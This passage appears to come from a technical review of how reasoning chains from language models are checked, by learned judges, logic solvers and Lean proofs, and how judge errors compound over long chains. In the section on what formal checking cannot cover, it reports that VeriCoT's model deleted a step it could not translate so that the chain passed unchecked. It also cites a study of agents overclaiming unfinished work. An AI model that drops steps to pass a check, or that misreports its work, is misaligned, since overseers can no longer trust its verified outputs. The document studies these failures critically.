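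These results understate what prompted judges can now do, because the judge was an eight-billion-parameter model that had to answer in one word. Letting a judge write out its reasoning greatly reduces false acceptances on syllogisms. LINC used the same small model to write its formulas, and newer methods produce far fewer malformed ones. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) has a model build each formula piece by piece, which raised the share of well-formed formulas on FOLIO from 81% to 99% for Gemma-2 27B, although a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning.

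### VANESSA and the tennis player

Sadeddine and Suchanek's own method, VANESSA, uses a learned judge only to test whether one simple sentence entails another. Hand-written patterns turn "Alex plays football and eats pasta" into two statements joined by "and". The judge then compares pairs of statements. If it labels "Alex plays football" as entailing "Alex does sports", the program adds that as a rule, and a solver checks whether the reasoning step follows. In the second Zelda step, for example, the judge must recognize that "'Legend of Zelda' sold 1m units" entails "1m copies of Legend of Zelda were sold", a pair simple enough for a person to check at a glance.

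The solver also leaves out two principles of classical logic. The first is that a contradiction entails everything, which is risky here because one mistaken rule from the judge can create a contradiction. The second is that a true statement follows from any condition, as in "If all pigs can fly, then the Earth revolves around the Sun". Using a conventional solver instead lowered the LLaMa3 version's precision on the same FOLIO chains from 0.81 to 0.69.

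VANESSA nevertheless accepted this argument:

- All professional tennis players are athletes.
- Djokovic is an athlete.
- Therefore Djokovic is a professional tennis player.

The argument has the same invalid form as the one about roses. The solver worked correctly, but the judge had classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", which made the proof trivial. Sadeddine and Suchanek suspect that the judge used information about Djokovic from its training. They traced 50 of the 61 false acceptances by the LLaMa3 version to wrong entailments like this one, and the other 11 to badly split sentences. Belief bias can remain in a formal proof if a learned judge supplies one of its rules, but the reader can see which rule to question.

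### VeriCoT and unstated premises

LINC and VANESSA check a step against its listed premises, but most reasoning leaves some premises out. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker that has a language model look for the missing ones. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. A language model translates it as:

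age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The solver, Z3, first checks whether this formula contradicts or follows from what the chain has already established. It does neither, because nothing yet connects ages with birth years. The language model then searches the question, the document and common sense for a suitable premise. It proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

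Z3 confirms that this premise is consistent with the earlier claims and that the step now follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. The user sees the premise and where it came from. A step fails if it contradicts earlier claims, or if the model can't translate it or find premises that support it.

Such formulas are easy to misread. If the step had said "at most 15", the checker would have rejected it for lack of support. Feng and colleagues write that it would have found a contradiction, but under their own formulas "at most 15" and "at most 18" can both be true, as they are for a ten-year-old.

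The solver can't check whether a premise is true or whether the document contains it. It would accept "the sky is purple" as readily as the rule about ages. A model could also make any step pass by adding the premise "if the earlier claims are true, so is this one". VeriCoT therefore has a language model judge each premise. Depending on the dataset, this judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the text as grounded in it, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. These percentages are the model's own verdicts, so they don't measure how often the judge was wrong.

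| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among them | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is clearly a good sign that the answer is correct. The evidence is weak for the other two datasets, where only about 86 and 56 chains passed. The advantage there is only two or three correct answers in biomedicine and four in law. Correct answers can also come from invalid steps, so the table does not show how often VeriCoT's verdicts on steps are right.

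### A theorem prover on 10,830 chains

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares verdicts on reasoning steps with human labels. In its system, MATP, GPT-4o translates a chain's premises, steps and conclusion together into formal logic. The theorem prover Vampire then tries to prove each step, and its negation, from the original premises. A step counts as true if Vampire proves it, false if Vampire proves its negation, and unknown if Vampire proves neither. A valid deduction from an earlier mistake therefore usually counts as false or unknown.

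The researchers collected 10,830 chains from ten language models. Three of the researchers labelled the steps in a sample of 600 chains by hand. The table gives macro-F1 over the three labels.

| Checker | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

The large gap exaggerates MATP's advantage as a checker, because the prompted judges often confused "false" with "unknown", which makes no difference to a user who wants to reject both. In a separate test, each checker sorted 200 ProntoQA chains that had been altered in known ways into four types. MATP sorted 99% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

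MATP also used the known answers. If Vampire's verdict on the final conclusion disagreed with the dataset's label, GPT-4o translated the problem again, up to three attempts. MATP still failed on 31.9% of the FOLIO chains, compared with about 1% for the other two datasets. About 4% of the FOLIO translations failed to run, and the other 28% ran but gave the wrong answer for the conclusion. Outside a benchmark there is no known answer to compare against, so the prover would have returned verdicts on these chains with no sign of an error. Some of the failures may be due to errors in FOLIO, since the researchers found several wrongly labelled problems in it.

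### Checking the translation

A solver guarantees that one formula follows from others, but the translation of each sentence into a formula still has to be trusted. In one FOLIO problem, GPT-4o left out the fact that a group was a boy band, which the conclusion depended on. In another, it used two predicates for "referee observer", so the prover could not connect two sentences about the same job. Mistakes like these tend to make a prover reject valid steps, while a translation that claims more than the sentence can make it accept invalid ones.

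Translation accuracy depends heavily on the sentences and the translator. Zheng, Li and colleagues found that 88.3% of GPT-4o's formulas for FOLIO premises were equivalent to the reference formulas. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested three small open models. On three collections of simple sentences, between 66% and 74% of the models' translations were faithful. On longer sentences that Clark and Katz designed to be difficult, only 23% were faithful, and 43% were not well-formed.

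Using a language model to check whether a formula matches its sentence reintroduces the leniency of learned judges. Clark and Katz gave the same small models correct formulas for the longer sentences, and copies with one change, such as a reversed "if … then". The best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. Stronger models would probably do better.

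Clark and Katz's own checker uses a hand-built grammar of English to find the possible readings of a sentence, then uses Z3 to test whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. It therefore accepts either formula for an ambiguous sentence such as "Every student read a book", which may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book. The checker made no errors in classifying the 2,000 correct and altered formulas. On translations written by the models, it occasionally accepted a reading that few people would intend, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P".

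This accuracy comes with lower coverage. In another experiment, a program answered a question only if the checker had approved the translation of every premise and of the question itself. All its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions and 56.7% of the ProntoQA ones. The sentences in these tests are simple and regular, and Clark and Katz wrote special translation rules for each domain, so the results may not carry over to ordinary prose.

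### Lean and AI mathematics in 2026

Formal checking is most advanced in mathematics, where many people now use Lean. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean dates from 2013 and addresses the problem that no researcher can personally verify every result. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks every inference. A reader can then rely on the proof without following it, but must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also discusses what readers must still check themselves.

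In 2026, AI developers used Lean for some of their most important results. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each with a Lean proof. There had been no progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade. Willison points out in *1st August 2026* (2026) that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and finds a proof. Mathematicians then write an explanation for publication.

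Sometimes a result is announced before it has a Lean proof. OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős had no Lean proof at first, but by 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had guided a model to a complete formal version, according to an account reposted by the link blog skybrian.

Many results still have no Lean proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Two days later, 162 of them had Lean verification and 560 did not, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). For these manuscripts, readers have to rely on human experts or on learned judges like those tested on olympiad proofs.

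### Errors in formal statements

Even experts make mistakes when they write theorems in Lean. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised 50 statements by hand and reviewed them. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and found that 11 were still wrong. The paper also notes that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had already needed 511 corrections.

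Some errors come from Lean's conventions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives the example of subtraction on natural numbers, which stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that ignores this may be false, or true for a trivial reason, even though it looks right. About 35% of the errors the researchers classified came from such subtleties.

Automatic checks of such statements have passed too many incorrect ones. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined the Herald model's translations of competition problems. An automated judge had passed about 97% of them, but people found only 60% to 70% correct. In *Sage* (2026), an automated check agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.1% of 45 statements, most of which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to judge.

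The strongest models now make few translation errors, so the judge's typical mistake is to reject a correct translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge translations of textbook statements into Lean. The judge rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only one and three of these, respectively. For six of seven earlier systems, at least 71% of the judge's rejections were real errors. The judge has not necessarily become worse, because the share of its rejections that are correct falls when there are fewer errors to find. The two models may also have seen the statements in training, since the textbooks are public.

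### What formal checking cannot yet cover

Some steps are hard to express in the logic that solvers use. In one of Feng and colleagues' legal examples, VeriCoT could not translate a step containing the claim that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because the claim expresses a possibility. When the language model received this error, it deleted the step, and the revised chain passed. MATP removes uncertain statements, such as those containing "not necessarily", before it checks a chain. In both cases, a chain can pass although nobody has checked its uncertain statements. Comparisons, dates and quantities also caused translation errors in FOLIO.

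Advanced mathematics can also be out of reach, because a Lean proof needs formal definitions of everything it mentions, and Lean's library does not contain all of mathematics. When GPT-5.2 helped to find a physics formula in February 2026, people checked the solution by hand. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), David Michael Roberts suspected that a Lean proof would need much more than the library contained. But the gap is closing quickly. By 2 October, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

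A solver is also the wrong tool for textual entailment. Given that Sarah put on running shoes and stretched at sunset, it would reject the conclusion that she is going for an evening run unless someone added a premise such as "anyone who puts on running shoes and stretches at sunset goes for a run". That premise would make the step valid, but it is false. A learned judge can score the conclusion as likely without treating it as proved.

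## How errors on single steps add up over a chain

A learned judge can make a mistake on any step, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the length of the chain. A solver can check a hundred steps as safely as one because it rarely makes a mistake about the formulas it receives. The examples below use o4-mini's rates from Mittal and Arike's altered-step test, where it caught 92% of wrong steps and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

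### The chance that a correct chain passes

Suppose a judge checks a correct chain one step at a time, and the chain passes only if every step does. Let *r* be the probability that the judge rejects a correct step, so it accepts the first step with probability 1 − *r*. If its mistakes are independent, a mistake on one step makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The judge then accepts two steps with probability (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*), and all *n* steps with probability:

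P(correct chain passes) = (1 − r)ⁿ

With *r* = 0.104 and *n* = 10, the chance that a correct chain passes is 0.896¹⁰, or about 33%. A judge that accepts about nine in ten correct steps therefore rejects about two in three correct ten-step chains.

| Steps in the chain | Passes if r = 0.104 | Passes if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 95% |
| 10 | 33% | 90% |
| 20 | 11% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 61% |

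To pass 90% of correct chains, a judge can reject at most about 1% of correct steps in ten-step chains, and about 0.2% in fifty-step chains. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) uses the same formula for programs that search for a solution and turn back whenever a learned verifier rejects their position. A single false rejection can permanently cut off the path to the solution, so a path twice as long can tolerate only half the false rejection rate.

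The same strict rule rejects most faulty chains. If one step of a ten-step chain is wrong, the chain passes only if the judge misses that step and accepts the other nine, which happens 3% of the time. If 5% of all steps are wrong at random, about 60% of ten-step chains are correct, and 21% of all chains pass. Of the chains that pass, 95% are correct, but so are half of the chains that the judge rejects. That many false rejections may be acceptable when it is easy to generate more chains, but not when someone has to examine every rejection.

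### How many flags are right

The last calculation depends on how common errors are, and so does precision, the share of flags that are right. Take 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong. The judge catches 46 of the wrong steps and also flags about 99 of the 950 correct ones. Only 46 of its 145 flags are right, or 32%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

P(wrong | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.92) / (0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.104) ≈ 0.32

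If only 1% of steps were wrong, 8% of the judge's flags would be correct, and if 20% were wrong, 69% would be. Mittal and Arike altered half the steps in their test, so about 90% of o4-mini's flags were correct. A judge can therefore seem reliable on a balanced test and still raise mostly false alarms on ordinary chains, where errors are rarer. The judge is much more reliable when it accepts a step. If 5% of all steps are wrong, only about 0.5% of the steps it accepts are wrong.

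Counting flags also exaggerates the number of errors. In this example the judge flags 14.5% of steps, nearly three times the true share of wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct such counts using the judge's two error rates, which researchers can estimate from a sample that people have labelled. If *w* is the share of wrong steps and *f* the share flagged, then *f* = 0.92*w* + 0.104(1 − *w*), so:

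w = (f − 0.104) / 0.816

With *f* = 0.1448, this gives back the true 5%. The correction repairs the total but can't identify which flags are false.

### When mistakes share a cause

A judge's mistakes on the steps of one chain are unlikely to be independent, because the steps share a topic, a writer and a notation. Suppose the judge rejects 52% of correct steps in the one chain in five that uses an unusual notation, and none in the other chains. Its average false rejection rate is still 10.4%, but a correct ten-step chain now passes about 80% of the time, instead of the 33% expected if mistakes were independent, because the false rejections are concentrated in a few chains.

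More generally, if the judge's error rate varies between chains, the pass rate is at least as high as the formula predicts for the same average error rate. The upper limit is 89.6%, reached when the judge rejects every step of some correct chains and no step of the others.

Shared causes don't change the average result of the Bayes calculation, which counts each flag separately. If the judge still catches 92% of errors everywhere, 32% of its flags are right overall, but the share is 9% in the chains with the confusing notation and 100% elsewhere. A user who could recognize the confusing chains would know which flags to trust.

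The strength of this effect for step judges is uncertain. When o4-mini read complete correct solutions, it passed about 60% of them. The median solution had 13 steps, and the formula predicts a 24% pass rate at that length. The comparison is rough because the judge had different instructions and gave one answer for the whole solution.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this dependence for a simpler checker, a program that uses fixed rules to compare final answers with stored ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics questions. The checker's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.530, where 0 would mean no relation. By a standard formula from survey research, eight such answers carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with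 units and 0.685 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions, which Xin did not separate out. If a step judge's false rejections were equally correlated within a chain, ten correct steps would all pass about 74% of the time under a beta-binomial model.

Errors can also cluster on one kind of item. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge marked answers against 130 checklist lines, and five of those lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. The same may happen in reasoning chains with steps such as "Let's call the numerator x", all of which a strict judge could reject because no earlier step entails them.

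Running the judge again on a flagged step helps rule out false alarms only if the judge doesn't simply repeat its mistakes. If two flags on the same step were independent, the chance that the step is wrong would rise from 32% to 80%. If the judge simply repeats its mistakes, the chance stays at 32%. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified how AI agents had reported unfinished work, and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases. A judge that made independent mistakes 10% of the time would do so in only about 43%. Either this judge is nearly always right or it repeats its mistakes, and running it again can't show which. Adding different judges helps less than their number suggests, because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that their mistakes overlap too.

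### Showing the judge only what a step uses

The designer controls one shared cause of error, which is the set of premises given to the judge. In the chain that used a nonexistent rule from AZ to SG, both too many and too few premises led to wrong verdicts. Irrelevant claims may also make the judge less accurate.

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of irrelevant claims. They had GPT-3.5 write solutions in a format that numbers every fact and step and lists what each step relies on, as in "#4 (by #1 #2)". A program then extracted each step with its cited premises, and GPT-3.5 judged the step without seeing the rest of the solution. A chain passed only if every step passed.

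Their test used six datasets, four on mathematics, one on dates and one on joining the last letters of words. They took 50 valid and 50 faulty chains from each, using human labels. The table gives averages over the six datasets, and the last column is balanced accuracy.

| What GPT-3.5 judged | Valid chains accepted | Faulty chains caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
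| Each step, with all earlier claims | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Each step, with cited premises only | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, without a worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Checking step by step caught many more faulty chains but rejected a third of the valid ones, as expected when each step is another chance for a false alarm. Removing the uncited claims reduced both kinds of error. The 12-point gain depended on the prompt and the task. Without a worked example, the method did little better than guessing. Accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on grade-school problems but stayed at 51% on the last-letters task, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and little can be removed.

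The method relies on correct citations. In one solution about rainfall, GPT-3.5 subtracted 0.35 inches from March's 0.81 but cited only the fact that April had 0.35 inches less. The judge correctly rejected the step as invalid, since the cited premise doesn't contain the 0.81, but the answer was right. When Ling and colleagues discarded chains that failed the check and then took a vote on the answer, accuracy fell on all six datasets, by about one point at most. They attribute much of the fall to chains like this one.

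They also tested majority voting on simple arithmetic problems, with up to ten verdicts per step. The share of valid chains accepted rose from 86% with one verdict to 92% with ten, but the share of faulty chains caught rose only from 38% to 40%. Voting removed some false alarms, but the judge seems to have missed the same errors each time.

### Tracing a mistake through later steps

Most chains don't cite the earlier statements each step relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add these citations afterwards. For each step, the model looks for the smallest set of earlier statements, or premises, that a reader would need to verify it. The judge then checks the step's calculation in isolation and its logic against those premises. Finally, a program follows the links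 between steps and marks any otherwise correct step that rests on a faulty one as an "accumulation error", the paper's term for a propagated error.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the test solutions for problems from four mathematics collections. Some solutions had right answers and some had wrong ones. In a third group, GPT-4o had inserted an error into a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 of the labelled items and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five, so the labels are slightly unreliable.

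Finding the premises was fairly easy. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the labelled premises, and 86% of those it named were correct. Missing a premise does more harm than adding an unnecessary one, because the step may be impossible to verify without it. Judging each step with these premises raised GPT-4o's average accuracy by 4 to 11 points, depending on the collection, and Qwen 2.5 72B's by 10 to 17. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, fell by 5 points on competition problems.

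The next table breaks down the accuracy for grade-school solutions with wrong answers.

| Judge and premises | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, selected premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, selected premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

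The smaller gains in the middle column are the better evidence that narrower premises improve the judge's own verdicts. The large gains in the last column don't show that the judge became much better at entailment, because with selected premises, a program labels propagated errors automatically once the judge has flagged an earlier step. When the judge was given all earlier steps, it had to recognize propagated errors by itself.

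The program also passes on false alarms, so if the judge wrongly rejects the second step, every step that depends on it is marked wrong too. With *r* = 0.104 and independent mistakes, a correct step that rests on nine others is marked correct only 33% of the time. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school solutions with right answers fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

Later work still selects premises. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), GPT-5 identifies the earlier steps that each new step directly relies on. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* gives each step its own local premises and treats the step as verified only after the judge has derived it from them. In repeated runs, this method rejected all the test proofs that presented false mathematics in a rigorous style.

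### How ARES scores a step

Both methods treat an earlier claim as either right or wrong, although the judge may be unsure. ARES, the method of You and colleagues, keeps that uncertainty. It starts with the claims in the given text, each with a prior probability of being sound (0.95 in the main experiments), and then works through the chain:

1. Include each given claim in the set of premises with its prior probability.
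2. Have the judge score the first step from 0 to 1, using only the claims in the set.
3. Add that step to the set with a probability equal to its score.
4. Score the next step with the new set, and continue to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole procedure *N* times and average the *N* scores for each step.

Suppose the judge gives claim A a score of 0.6. It gives the next claim, B, a score of 1.0 if A is among the premises and 0.1 if not. B's score is then 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the judge were given all earlier claims as premises, it would score B at 1.0, even though B rests on a doubtful premise.

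In principle one could calculate the exact score by going through every possible set of premises and weighting each by its probability. For given claims, the probability of a set is the product of one factor per claim:

pᵢ^aᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − aᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the claim's prior, and aᵢ is 1 if the set includes the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The published formula has a misprint: its second exponent is aᵢ instead of 1 − aᵢ. For a prior of 0.95, the misprinted formula gives a factor of 0.0475 for including the claim and 1 for leaving it out, instead of 0.95 and 0.05. The published sampling procedure is correct, so the misprint should not affect the results. Sampling is necessary because each claim doubles the number of possible sets. With ten given claims, the tenth step has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sets.

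ARES scores can shrink along a chain for the same reason that pass rates do. In the experiments, the judge rated each step with one of seven phrases, and "likely" counted as 0.8. If each step rates "likely" given the one before it and 0 without it, the tenth step scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That score is reasonable for a chain of plausible guesses but far too low for a valid proof whose steps the judge rated only "likely".

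### What the sampling bound guarantees

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a chain of *m* steps, the estimated scores are all within ε of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if:

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For one step, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). The chance of such an error on at least one of *m* steps is at most *m* times that bound, and setting 2m·exp(−2Nε²) equal to δ gives the formula.

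For ten steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the natural logarithm of 400 is 5.99, and dividing by 0.02 gives 299.6, so 300 runs are enough. Chain length has little effect, since a fifty-step chain needs 380 runs, but halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the number. In practice, You et al. needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of runs, because many runs produce the same premises and the program can reuse the judge's earlier verdict. If the judge always returns 0 or 1 and every given claim is certain, one run is enough.

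The "soundness guarantees" in the ARES paper's title concern the judge's own score. They limit the error from running the procedure 300 times instead of forever, but not the error from a bad judge. Suppose a judge rates it certain that "Djokovic is an athlete" entails "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", as the judge inside VANESSA did. If the first claim is also certain, ARES will give the second a score of 1.00. The runs are independent because a program draws the premises at random, but the same judge makes the same mistake in each, so more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake. You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES can only improve on judges that already get entailment right, and that poorly calibrated judges lead to unreliable scores.

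### Results on artificial and existing chains

You and colleagues tested ARES on two existing collections, PRMBench and DeltaBench, and two of their own. Pandit and colleagues describe PRMBench as correct PRM800K solutions into which a language model has inserted errors. DeltaBench contains long chains. ClaimTrees is the artificial collection of rules such as "AZ → DG", with one rule missing. The fourth collection consists of recipes rewritten as rules, with an ingredient removed. GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, and the scores are macro-F1.

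| Collection | ARES | Each step, with all earlier claims | Whole chain at once | Best of ROSCOE and ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 57.0 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 | 57.1 |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 | 51.3 |
| Recipes | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 | 48.3 |

The last column shows a retest of the earliest step checkers, in which You et al. replaced the original NLI classifiers with the same language model that the other methods used. The scores remained low, probably because these versions compare claims in pairs, while a step in ClaimTrees needs both a rule and a fact. On ClaimTrees, one version of ReCEval gave every step the same verdict. But with the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, one version of ROSCOE, an older method, beat ARES on the recipes, 60.1 to 51.7.

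ARES had its largest lead on ClaimTrees, and the lead grew as the chains got longer. These scores come from a version that always included the given claims. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

| Steps | ARES | Whole chain at once | Each step, with all earlier claims | Perfect judge of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 | 67 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 53.8 | 52 |
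| 20 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 44.0 | 44 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 40 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 38 |

For the judge that sees all earlier claims, most of the fall in scores comes from the labels rather than from a failure to reason over long chains. ClaimTrees labels every step after the missing rule as wrong, even if it follows from the step before. A perfect judge of validity would flag only the step that uses the missing rule. Because about half of all steps in ClaimTrees are labeled wrong, such a judge would get the scores in the last column, which are close to GPT-4o-mini's.

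A further experiment supports this explanation. When You and colleagues inserted false steps on which nothing else depended, the judge that was given all earlier claims scored 98 to 99, about the same as ARES. ARES is therefore useful for identifying which later conclusions still have support, but its lead on ClaimTrees does not show that it judges single inferences better.

Someone who only wants to accept or reject a chain doesn't need labels for propagated errors, because the first error is enough to reject it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) accordingly defines the verifier's task as finding only the first faulty step, and calls it a "soundness mistake" when the verifier places that step too late.

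On DeltaBench, ARES scored 33 points higher than a judge that read the whole chain at once. Almost all of this gain came from checking steps separately, since a judge that checked each step given all earlier claims scored within a point of ARES. The whole-chain judge also lost points because it sometimes returned the wrong number of scores.

ARES had no advantage on PRMBench. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 64.0 and the plain prompted judge 64.3, a difference well within the margin of error. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 63.6 and the plain judge 67.5. A process reward model scored 74.9 by itself and 73.6 as the judge inside ARES. To explain this, You and colleagues suggest that errors in the existing collections propagate less, and that the labels don't always record propagation when it happens. Wang and colleagues regard a single verdict on the whole chain as a strong baseline for deciding whether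 a mathematical solution is acceptable. They think it is limited mainly on long chains and in locating errors.

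## What happens when judges filter answers or train models

Developers use judges to choose among finished answers, to correct a reasoning chain while a model is writing it, and to reward a model during training. False acceptances and false rejections have different consequences in each use. A judge may also make more errors once developers use its verdicts to select answers, so it can perform worse in use than on a benchmark.

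### Choosing among finished answers

In the simplest filter, a model writes answers until the judge accepts one. After a false rejection the model just makes another attempt, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. False acceptances are therefore usually worse, unless correct answers are rare or the judge rejects nearly all of them.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes such filters with three probabilities. A sampled answer is correct with probability *p*, the judge accepts a correct answer with probability *a*, and it accepts a wrong one with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule:

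P(correct | accepted) = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Extra samples raise the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites realistic error rates from a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500 mathematics problems. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

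The next table shows the calculated chance that the user gets a correct answer to a hard question, one that the model answers correctly one time in ten. In every column, the judge accepts 83.8% of correct answers, and the user gets no answer if the judge rejects every answer.

| Samples allowed | b = 0 | b = 1% | b = 33.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 30% | 29% | 19% |
| 16 | 75% | 71% | 22% |
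| 64 | over 99% | 90% | 22% |

With the MATH-500 judge, the success rate stops rising at 22%. Until the number of samples gets large, the judge in the middle column does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, in general, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* × *b* when there are *N* samples.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on programming tasks. Their checkers were unit tests rather than learned judges, but a false acceptance has the same effect with either. They sampled many programs from each model, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran a much larger set of tests on those. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first tests and failed the second. For some models, even the programs that passed the first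 tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let those models match it.

When wrong answers do harm, repeated sampling can make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the scoring didn't penalize extra attempts, and it was zero for some weak models when the penalty was high. If a model has failed a task several times, the task is probably hard for it, and an answer that is eventually accepted is more likely to be wrong. With the MATH-500 judge, an accepted answer is correct 71% of the time when half of the samples are correct, but only 22% of the time when a tenth are.

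The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write 64 answers to each of about 4,400 problems and then judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models contradicted themselves less often, and when they made an early mistake, the rest of the solution tended to be consistent with it.

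Filtering therefore helped most when the model writing the answers was weak or middling. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, filtering with GPT-4o as the judge cut the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the stronger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. When the model writing the answers was strong, filtering added at most about 10 points, and a seven-billion-parameter judge was nearly as useful as GPT-4o because neither caught many of the errors.

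Zhou and colleagues also found that false rejections can be harmful. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The judges tended to solve the problem and compare their result with the given answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections included a mistake in the judge's own solution.

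### Adding more judges

Using a panel of judges might reduce false acceptances. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs from each of three ChaosNLI collections. For each pair, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

On the MNLI pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The survey formula that Xin applied to checker errors then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

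9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

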